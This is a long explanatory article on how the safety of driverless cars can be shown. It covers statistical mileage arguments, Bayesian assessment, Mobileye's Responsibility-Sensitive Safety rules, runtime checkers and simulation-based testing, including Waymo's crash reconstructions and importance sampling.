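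The RAND benchmark is also a poor match for a robotaxi. It covers the whole country, including freeways, trucks and motorcycles, and it dates from 2013. The human rate changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and 173 million miles would have been enough. If the right figure for the streets where Waymo drives were half the national one, the company would need 550 million miles.

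An answer may still come fairly soon if the cars are much safer. If they cut deaths by 80 per cent, roughly as much as they cut injuries, there would be an 87 per cent chance of no more than two deaths in 578 million miles, about twice the present total. That would be few enough to pass. A fleet of 20,000 cars, Waymo's reported target, would cover a billion miles a year if each car drove 50,000. RAND's calculation assumed 100 test cars, so its timescales no longer apply to Waymo, the largest operator, though Waymo is already carrying the public while it collects these miles.

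### The older argument about critical software

Computer scientists had met the same difficulty in aircraft and nuclear plants. The figure most often quoted for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and ten thousand copies running together would still take 114 years.

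Engineers fix the faults that testing finds, but testing exposes the frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing the first few bugs had cut the failure probability from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years.

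Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express this limit as a probability. If someone with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$, so it has only an even chance of lasting as long again. Anyone who wants to claim much more than they have observed must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini thought that software developers seldom had them.

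Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They stood by their message but said they had never set a fixed numerical limit. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt then became whether testers could trust the simulator and the program used to identify failures.

Safety is easier to prove for cars than for airliners. At 25 mph, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, roughly 270 times the airliner standard of one failure in a billion hours. Robotaxi companies also run thousands of copies of the same system at once, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten. By their argument, road testing cannot prove a low death rate before release, but enough driving afterwards still could.

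### Adding what engineers already believe

People who put a driverless car on the road know more about it than its mileage, and Bayesian statistics can take that other knowledge into account. An assessor first gives a probability to each possible death rate (the "prior"), then raises or lowers those probabilities based on the miles driven. When few or no deaths have occurred, however, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

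Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only one or two limited statements. Of all the priors that fit them, it uses the one least favourable to the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the RAND problem. Their assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the car's death rate is no higher than $\epsilon$, a hundredth of the human rate $r$. The least favourable prior places the remaining probability, $1-\theta$, on a rate barely above $r$, because a car that is only just too dangerous is the hardest kind to detect. After $n$ miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

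$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-rn}}$$

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for $n$ gives the mileage:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues published the figures for 10 and 90 per cent, and the other two follow from their formula. An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost exactly the RAND mileage. One who starts at 95 per cent needs no driving, because they have already assumed more than the test was meant to show.

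The method is therefore only as good as the grounds for the 90 per cent. These could come from the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion and sees a development method succeed $n$ times out of $n$: they should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes in a row, where each success is a driverless system known to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and no such record exists. Aiming for ten times safer makes the belief easier to defend and raises the required mileage only from 69 million to 76 million, but the belief still needs evidence.

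Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better source would be a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Such verification could justify high confidence that the car will stop when the subsystem detects danger, but it gives less reason to believe that the sensors will detect the danger.

After one death, and with the same 90 per cent prior, conservative inference requires about 1.56 billion miles, against 435 million by the RAND method. The least favourable prior is now one in which the good car would cause only one death in $10^{15}$ miles. A death is so unlikely with such a car that it shifts most of the assessor's belief to the possibility that the car is dangerous.

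*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether to let a car proceed or to intervene. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log gives only the total number of failures, without separating the two kinds, even an assessment meant to be conservative can be dangerously optimistic.

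### Miles driven by older software

All these calculations assume a constant death rate, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo's total combines miles from many software and hardware versions because dividing them would leave too few for each version. Waymo points out that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Pooling is reasonable for finding out whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it does not show that next month's release is safe.

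*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strictest position, that only miles driven by the same version count, because a change meant to remove one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how bad the new one might be. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to do harm as good. On this view, every update resets the count to zero, so a fleet that updates its software often could never reach 275 million miles.

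Zhao and colleagues worked out a middle course. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to pass with the 90 per cent prior. The miles the new version needs then depend on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

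Miles driven before an update count in full only if the assessor is certain that the update did not make the vehicle less safe. If the assessor is only 80 per cent certain, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the assessor had direct grounds for believing the old version was safe but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. Driving more miles with the old version doesn't remove that doubt, and beyond a certain point it adds to it, because a nearly perfect predecessor is harder to equal.

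Frequent updates make the problem worse. If an assessor is 99 per cent sure that each of twelve successive updates did not make the car worse, and the doubts are independent, the assessor can be only 89 per cent sure that none of them did.

The same reasoning applies when the software stays the same but the conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) argues against either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In its example, a car has driven safely through a city's winter and now faces its summer, when difficult situations are rarer (9 per cent of the total instead of 14). Given 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 trouble-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario adds less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

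Companies can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to do this, using safe operation on a small scale as evidence for expanding to a larger one. But the early stages reveal little about deaths. A version ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a 90 per cent chance of completing its first million miles without killing anyone. If it also injured people at ten times the human rate, it would cause about eight injuries over the same distance, so a company tracking injuries would have a good chance of noticing the problem in time.

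## Safety rules written as mathematics and enforced by a separate computer

Engineers can measure a car's death rate from road miles only after it has carried the public for years, and every software update weakens that evidence. Before the first trip, they can write down how the car must behave and prove mathematically that a car behaving this way cannot cause a certain kind of crash. The proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including situations nobody has tested.

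The best-known attempt to write driving safety rules as mathematics is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a target of no more than one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of its rough figure for human drivers. It estimates that proving this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles.

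No rule can keep a car out of every crash, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if another car swerves into it. RSS is therefore designed to ensure that a car never causes a crash, and it turns the legal duty of care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not force its way through just because it has priority, and it must take care where its view is limited. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

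### The safe following distance

The rule about hitting someone from behind is the easiest to put into mathematics. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still speeding up. The car behind takes a moment to respond and then brakes less hard. To be safe, it needs a gap of at least

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r p + \frac{a p^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a p)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}}\right)$$

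where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- $p$ is the response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does
- $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- $b_{\min}$ is the deceleration the rear car can be sure of achieving
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.

With both cars at 30 m/s (67 mph), $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 5$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared, the formula gives:

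| | $p$ = 0.5 s | $p$ = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's distance before it brakes | 15 m | 47 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 96 m | 109 m |
| Less the front car's braking distance | −56 m | −56 m |
| Safe gap | 55 m | 100 m |

A computer that responds in half a second can therefore follow slightly closer than the usual two-second rule of thumb. A person who needs 1.5 seconds should stay 100 metres back, though hardly anyone does. At this speed, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds more than 4 metres to the safe distance. This matters for designs that move some of the computing off the vehicle. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rule to such designs.

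### What the theorem guarantees

RSS classes any gap smaller than $d$ as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". For up to $p$ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than $a$. Then it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Since $d$ allows for the worst case, this response cannot end in a collision. It leaves the car stopped or at a safe distance, so by induction the same argument covers every later dangerous moment.

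The car can also run the check quickly. It considers each neighbour separately, calculates an acceleration limit for each, and obeys the strictest. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the condition involves only current speeds and positions, so a computer can use present data to settle a question about the future. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rule for following another vehicle in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, proved that it prevents collisions, and translated the model into Python code while preserving the proof.

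RSS provides two guarantees. First, a car that always responds properly will not run into the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. Second, there will be no collisions if every road user follows the full set of rules, which also cover lane changes, junctions and hidden objects. On real roads, some drivers break these rules, so a car that follows RSS can still be in a crash that somebody else causes.

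Both guarantees assume that the sensors report the scene correctly, that the car's own brakes deliver $b_{\min}$, and that other people behave reasonably. For example, RSS lets a car passing a parked bus assume that no hidden pedestrian will run out in front of it. If a child does run out, the theorem still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid hitting the child.

Stricter assumptions make driving slower and less practical. If the car behind assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, the 55-metre gap would grow to 111 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values, because the choice determines how much risk from other people's behaviour a car may ignore.

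### Ice, slopes and uncertain measurements

Small errors in these values can be serious. Suppose the rear car keeps its 55-metre gap, but worn brakes or a damp road limit its braking to 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. In the worst case, it hits the stopped car in front at about 50 km/h.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identified many possible sources of such errors. It was a friendly critique, as Intel, Mobileye's parent company, employed Weast and supported the research. A downhill slope weakens braking. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for stopping. Friction can differ between two tracks in the same snowy lane, so the front car may stop on cleared tarmac while the one behind slides on ice. Sensor readings always carry some error, and a run of bad readings is always possible, so no proof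 that depends on sensor readings can be absolute.

Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following gaps at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. When both cars had good brakes and a good surface, the gap was about 40 metres. When the rear car was on ice and the front car was on a good surface, it was 695 metres. No fixed assumption about ice would be both practical in summer and safe in winter.

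Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the rear car brakes harder than the front car. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, which is enough only if the front car can brake harder, as the original proof assumes. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with the other values from the example above, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the cars would collide while braking if they started less than about 1.9 metres apart. Koopman and colleagues supplied a corrected formula.

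To address the larger problem, they propose dividing the operating domain into many small sets of conditions, such as a flat, dry highway at 54 to 56 mph, and proving a safe gap for each. The car must then identify which set it is in. For instance, it would switch to the rules for ice when approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather, before detecting any ice. This confines all the uncertainty to whether the car has identified the conditions correctly, which engineers can study. But a car that fails to anticipate the ice will still keep a gap that was proved safe only for other conditions.

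*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that measurements of sensor performance should count only errors that could lead to a crash, which engineers can identify using a model such as RSS. Missing an object a mile away, or in one video frame out of sixty, may not matter. Counting only dangerous errors makes the target more sensible, but engineers still have to show that the sensors meet it.

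An industry committee whose voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia took up the question of what counts as reasonable behaviour. The engineering association IEEE published the resulting standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the assumptions that a safety model must at least consider about other road users' speed, heading, rate of heading change, braking capability and response time (IEEE, 2021). The assumptions are limited to what is "reasonably foreseeable", because a car that expected every pedestrian to step into the road could never set off. IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment in May 2026 covers more scenarios and kinds of road user. A companion guide from April 2025, IEEE 3321, helps developers choose the actual values.

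The standard does not address Koopman's point about measurement. IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### A simple computer that can overrule a complex one

A proof about a rule helps only if the car obeys the rule, and a modern planner is too complex for engineers to prove that the car always will. They can instead add a runtime checker, which works roughly like train protection. The usual design, the simplex architecture, has a complex controller that normally drives, a simple controller limited to safe actions, and a switch between them. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how RSS fits into this design. When the gap becomes dangerous, the switch hands control to the simple controller, which carries out the proper response. The complex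 controller takes over again once the gap is comfortably safe. Engineers need to verify only the switch and the simple controller, so they can replace the planner without verifying the new one.

Simulations suggest that such a layer can prevent many crashes. *SafetyNet* (2021) added one to a machine-learned planner and cut simulated collisions by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5 per cent. The layer most often intervened because the planned path left the drivable surface or crossed the predicted path of another road user. It could do little to protect road users the car had failed to detect.

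A checker that intervenes too readily can be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* gives the example of a car that brakes whenever any one of its three kinds of sensor signals a need to, which triples the rate of unnecessary braking. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested a design that compares several complete driving systems and switches between them, making an emergency stop only as a late resort. In simulation, the version with three systems was safer than every design with two and kept the car driving more of the time, but it was not guaranteed to catch every fault.

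### When the planner and the checker fail together

The case for a checker rests on multiplication. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses one mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a mistake gets past both at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

per hour, or once in 10 million hours. Now suppose that a tenth of the planner's mistakes have a cause that also blinds the checker, such as a dirty camera that both rely on. The checker catches none of these, so the rate becomes

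$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}\right) \approx \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

The combined system is a hundred times worse than if the two computers failed independently. If every uncaught mistake killed someone, the independent pair would be safer than human drivers, who cause about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, but the pair with shared causes of failure would be nearly 40 times as deadly as human drivers. Improving the checker would barely help, because even one that caught every other mistake would leave the rate at one in 100,000 hours. The shared causes have to be removed, and they are hard to measure. If just one mistake in a thousand has a shared cause, the rate is double what independence would give.

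Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same multiplication for sensing, which their theorem leaves out. They propose three separate sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each is wrong with probability $p$ (here not the response time), and any two fail together at most $c$ times as often as independent systems would, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most $6cp^2$. With $p$ at one in 100,000 and $c$ near 1, that is less than one in a billion. Testers would then need about 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion. They argue from physics that $c$ is small, because bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras.

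Neural networks can make many of the same errors even when they are designed and trained differently. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks to classify small images, varying the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even the errors of the most dissimilar networks had a correlation of nearly 0.6. For rare errors, this means that when one network is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time. At that correlation, two systems that each failed once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in 170,000 hours, compared with once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent.

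Training the networks to make different mistakes removed the correlation but made each network worse. Giving them different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, helped more, but not enough to achieve the promised saving in test data. These were toy problems, and a camera and a radar differ more than two views of a digit, so 0.6 is not an estimate for real cars. Still, given these results, anyone who assumes that errors are independent needs to show evidence for it.

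### Why neural networks resist proof

RSS can be proved because it defines a safe gap precisely. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of a cyclist in terms of pixels, so nobody can state a theorem that a perception system recognizes cyclists correctly. Verification programs can prove narrower facts, such as that no brightness change below a certain size will alter a network's answer for one particular photograph. Each photograph needs its own proof, and the proof doesn't show that the network's original answer was right.

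End-to-end driving makes this harder, because engineers can no longer test perception, prediction and planning separately and then reason about the combination. Marco Pavone, who leads autonomous vehicle research at NVIDIA, said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". A single network may not produce the list of objects and distances that a rule like RSS needs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, found that formal verification of these systems lags far behind benchmark testing, and that most published safety gains are better test scores rather than guarantees.

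Some researchers try to use the network's own uncertainty. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reviews monitors that flag scenes unlike the training data. In one method, a second network learns to compress and rebuild familiar images. A poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unfamiliar, and the car could then slow down or stop. The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* argues that engineers could bound perception failures and use those bounds in a proof like the one for RSS, to give a guarantee that holds with a known probability. A commenter objected that this would require a perfect measure of what the system does not know, which is impossible in an open world. The objection rules out certainty, but a bound that usually holds would still be useful if testers could check it.

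### Hybrid designs

Most companies that have described their designs combine a learned driver with a separate check. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose human driver remains responsible, NVIDIA software runs an end-to-end system alongside a conventional safety system. According to NVIDIA, the conventional system has its own perception and planning, which should reduce the number of shared failures. GM's *Compound AI* describes learned paths that must pass checks on physics, drivable space and safety margins.

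Waymo also has a separate onboard layer that checks every path its main model proposes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, warned that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial reason to stress this, since some rivals rely on a single network. But Waymo (2026) describes its own checker as "AI-based" too. It therefore lacks the main advantage of the simplex design, a checker simple enough to verify. Its value depends on how rarely it makes the same mistakes as the main model, and Gottschalk and colleagues found the rate of such shared mistakes hard to reduce.

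Research prototypes from 2026 apply checks to driving models that also reason in words. *AutoAgent0* (2026) uses a rule-based verifier to accept or reject a learned planner's proposals. If the verifier rejects them all, a second planner works out a recovery. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* tests whether the planned path matches the manoeuvre the model has described. This can catch a model that describes a stop but plans to drive on, but not one that misreads the scene and plans a path consistent with that mistake. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) tested a simplex switch on such a model in a simulator. The simulator gave the backup controller the true position of every road user, which a car on a real road will not have.

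Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two of the three people who devised RSS, have moved some way back towards statistics. In 2017 they called it naive to try to guarantee safety by counting miles, but *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and to eliminate unreasonable risks. Mobileye calculates separate failure rates for perception and for driving decisions. RSS addresses the decisions, but the failure rate for perception still has to come from data.

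## Simulation and test-track evidence

Driving on public roads before release provides little evidence about safety, so engineers also stage dangerous situations, mostly in software and sometimes on a closed track. This is called scenario-based testing. A scenario is a short traffic situation, such as a car cutting in ahead, and each combination of speeds and distances is a separate test case.

Engineers can simulate crashes without hurting anyone and repeat the whole set of tests on every software release. But the results apply to real roads only if the simulated traffic, sensors and brakes behave like real ones.

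### Where scenarios come from

Crash records describe situations that have already hurt people, though police reports are often vague about speeds and timing. Experts list the skills that any driver needs, similar to a driving-test syllabus. Companies add situations that their fleets encounter on the road.

The most useful fleet logs come from moments when a test driver took over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company works out what would have happened otherwise. Engineers start the driving software at the car's recorded position and speed, feed it the recorded sensor data, and simulate the path it would have taken. If that path overlaps another road user's, there might have been a crash. But the overlap may be false, because the driver behind was reacting to what the test driver did, so the engineers also simulate how that driver would have reacted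 to the software's driving. In 6.1 million miles during 2019, Waymo counted 18 real contacts and 29 that occurred only in simulation.

Software can also generate thousands of scenarios, but they may be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compared generated crashes with real ones. Vehicles in real crashes brake harder as the collision approaches, but those in crashes from two earlier generators mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. A self-driving car that fails such a test may have failed because the other vehicle behaved unrealistically. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, reproduces the braking.

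### Pass marks and coverage

The simplest pass mark is no collision, but some collisions are unavoidable, so testers have to decide which cases are fair. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for independent testers who cannot inspect the software. The team measured how hard drivers braked in 11,701 real cut-ins from recorded traffic, then ranked possible cut-in test cases by the braking each one requires. They discarded cases that need almost no reaction and those that need more braking than any recorded driver managed. Of the remaining cases, they classed as high-risk those that require braking harder than all but 1 per cent of the recorded drivers managed.

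A car can also pass a test by driving too cautiously. In the team's trial, the open-source driving software Autoware never hit a car that cut in, but it overreacted in about four fifths of the cases. Needless hard braking is also risky, so the method grades safety margins as well as collisions.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions in an operating domain, so they have to argue that their sample covers the rest. Ten features, such as weather and road type, with five settings each make nearly ten million combinations. Liu and colleagues chose 14 driving skills that matched crash types making up 63.3 per cent of reported crashes in the Michigan county where they work. For each skill, they assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and that riskier cases must be more alike for this to hold. They therefore place more tests among the riskier cases, until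 the calculated confidence reaches 95 per cent.

That confidence depends on the assumption about similar cases, which is reasonable for brakes. But a neural network's output can change abruptly between two nearly identical inputs. The 95 per cent applies only to the chosen skills, so it does not cover the other 37 per cent of crashes.

### The fatal crashes of Chandler, Arizona

Waymo's best-known simulation study, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), simulated how the company's software would have handled fatal crashes in Chandler, a city in its Phoenix service area. The study started with all 107 that occurred there between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who the client was or what the work was for.

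The researchers, all from Waymo, called the road user who made the first surprising move the initiator and the one who had to react the responder. They then replaced each driver in turn with Waymo's software. They left out motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists and heavy vehicles, as well as roads with speed limits above 45 mph and places where the map did not fit, which left 72 crashes and 91 roles.

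If the original driver had been speeding, Waymo's software, which keeps to the speed limit, would reach the junction later and avoid the crash only by luck. The team therefore shifted the software's starting point so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. In the simulation, the other driver never took evasive action. The team ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

| Role taken by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
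|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

The perfect score for initiators shows only that the simulated software stops at red lights, stays in its lane and waits for a gap before turning. Driverless cars may start crashes in ways that people do not, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that records of human crashes cannot reveal all of these. The responder results are more informative, but the original drivers are a low standard for comparison, since police had reported many of the people involved as impaired.

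*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) set a higher standard by comparing the software with a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, which no real driver does consistently. The model is called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). The model driver begins with an expectation, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning, and abandons it as evidence builds up, so its response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious. Waymo fitted these response times to recordings of real drivers. Once the model driver reacts, it reaches full braking of 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.3 seconds, and it can also swerve.

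The team set aside the three rear-end crashes, which no response could have prevented. In 20 of the other 36 responder cases, Waymo's software avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, often by slowing early. The comparison covers the remaining 16:

| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

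Scanlon and colleagues published the study again in April 2026, through SAE International, with the same figures.

A lead of two crashes is weak evidence. If the software and the model driver were equally good, and their results differed in two cases, both cases would favour Waymo by chance one time in four. The injury figures are somewhat stronger evidence, because Waymo's software had the lower injury risk in all six cases where either crashed. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, so they repeatedly test one skill. The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of the six cases, the model driver had not begun to react before the impact.

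The model driver takes over only when the emergency begins, at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. This separates the emergency response from the careful driving beforehand, but a change in the software then also changes the benchmark. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a new release that had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Relative to the model driver, the increase was only one collision, because the car's new behaviour also changed when the model driver began to react. A company that looked only at this comparison could miss a decline in safety.

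Waymo also built the software, the simulator and the model driver. Some of its choices put the software at a disadvantage, such as assuming unusually long computing delays. Others may have helped, such as simulating sensors at their average performance and leaving out most of the surrounding traffic. The software avoided some crashes only by small margins. Waymo has also used the model driver outside research, citing it in 2026 after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica.

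### Making a one-in-a-million crash common

Replaying known crashes does not show how often a car would crash. Engineers can estimate that by simulating ordinary traffic and counting the crashes, but crashes are as rare in a realistic simulation as on the road.

Suppose the probability $p$ of a crash is one in a million per simulated trip. In $n$ trips, the expected number of crashes is $np$, and the actual count typically differs from this by about $\sqrt{np}$. The relative error is therefore about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 100 crashes, which requires about 100 million trips.

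Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer trips. Engineers make dangerous behaviour more frequent and then correct for having done so. If a trip $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in natural traffic and $q(x)$ in the altered traffic, a crash on that trip counts as $P(x)/q(x)$ of a crash. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ ends in a crash}]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

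If the altered traffic makes every kind of crash 10,000 times more likely, one trip in 100 ends in a crash, and each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. After 10,000 trips there are about 100 crashes, which count as 0.01 of a crash in total. Dividing by 10,000 trips gives an estimated rate of one crash per million trips, again with an error of about 10 per cent.

The method can fail without warning if it misses a cause. Suppose a tenth of the crashes have a cause that the altered traffic makes no more frequent. The chance that 10,000 trips will include such a crash is then only one in a thousand. The estimate will almost always be 10 per cent too low, and the data will contain no sign of the error. If such a crash does appear, it counts as a whole crash and pushes the estimate to about 100 times the true figure. The method is still "unbiased" in the statistical sense, which means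 only that its estimates are right on average.

### The *Nature* study and what followed

It is hard to decide which behaviour to make more frequent when dozens of vehicles move at once. Feng, Sun and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, trained a neural network to choose in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. The US Department of Transportation and the National Science Foundation funded the work, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* from the research centre CCAT.

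In the team's simulator, the other vehicles normally drive as recorded human drivers do. At selected moments, the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this task because the network learns nothing from uneventful moments, which make up more than 99 per cent of the total. The team therefore deleted them and trained the network on the rest. The training penalised crashes that carry large weights in the estimate, because they make it unstable.

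The team then counted how many tests it needed to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence:

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
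| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the first setting, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent but cut the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100. About 9,400 tests would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight, but the weights were uneven, so the team needed nearly ten times as many.

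In the track tests, the team drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around empty tracks while a computer added virtual vehicles, so the car could "crash" without damage. The study covered other vehicles and the shape of the road but left out weather and other factors.

Importance sampling gives the answer that a long run of the same simulator would give, but faster, so if the simulator is wrong, the answer will be wrong too.

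The Michigan group has kept developing the approach. *TeraSim* (2025) made it available as open-source software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied it to a recent version of Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skill tests. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 per cent of cases. In simulated traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as the average human driver. Autoware is a research platform, so these results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, but they show that the method can identify unsafe driving software without putting it on the road.

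### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

One way to check a simulator is to fill it with simulated human drivers and see whether they crash as often as real ones. In the simulated Mcity, they crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports a similar match at one roundabout, with 125 simulated crashes per million kilometres and 121 real ones.

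The Mcity simulator produces crashes by making simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle. Liu and colleagues adjusted how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembled the real one, so the match is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. A better check would be to compare its output with crash records the team had never seen, from another town. Even then, the match would concern human drivers, while the test is about how a machine behaves among them.

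Simulated sensors need a separate check. Waymo compares their output with recordings from real sensors, which works only where a car has already driven. Simulators that rebuild a street from recordings also tend to produce flawed images when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route.

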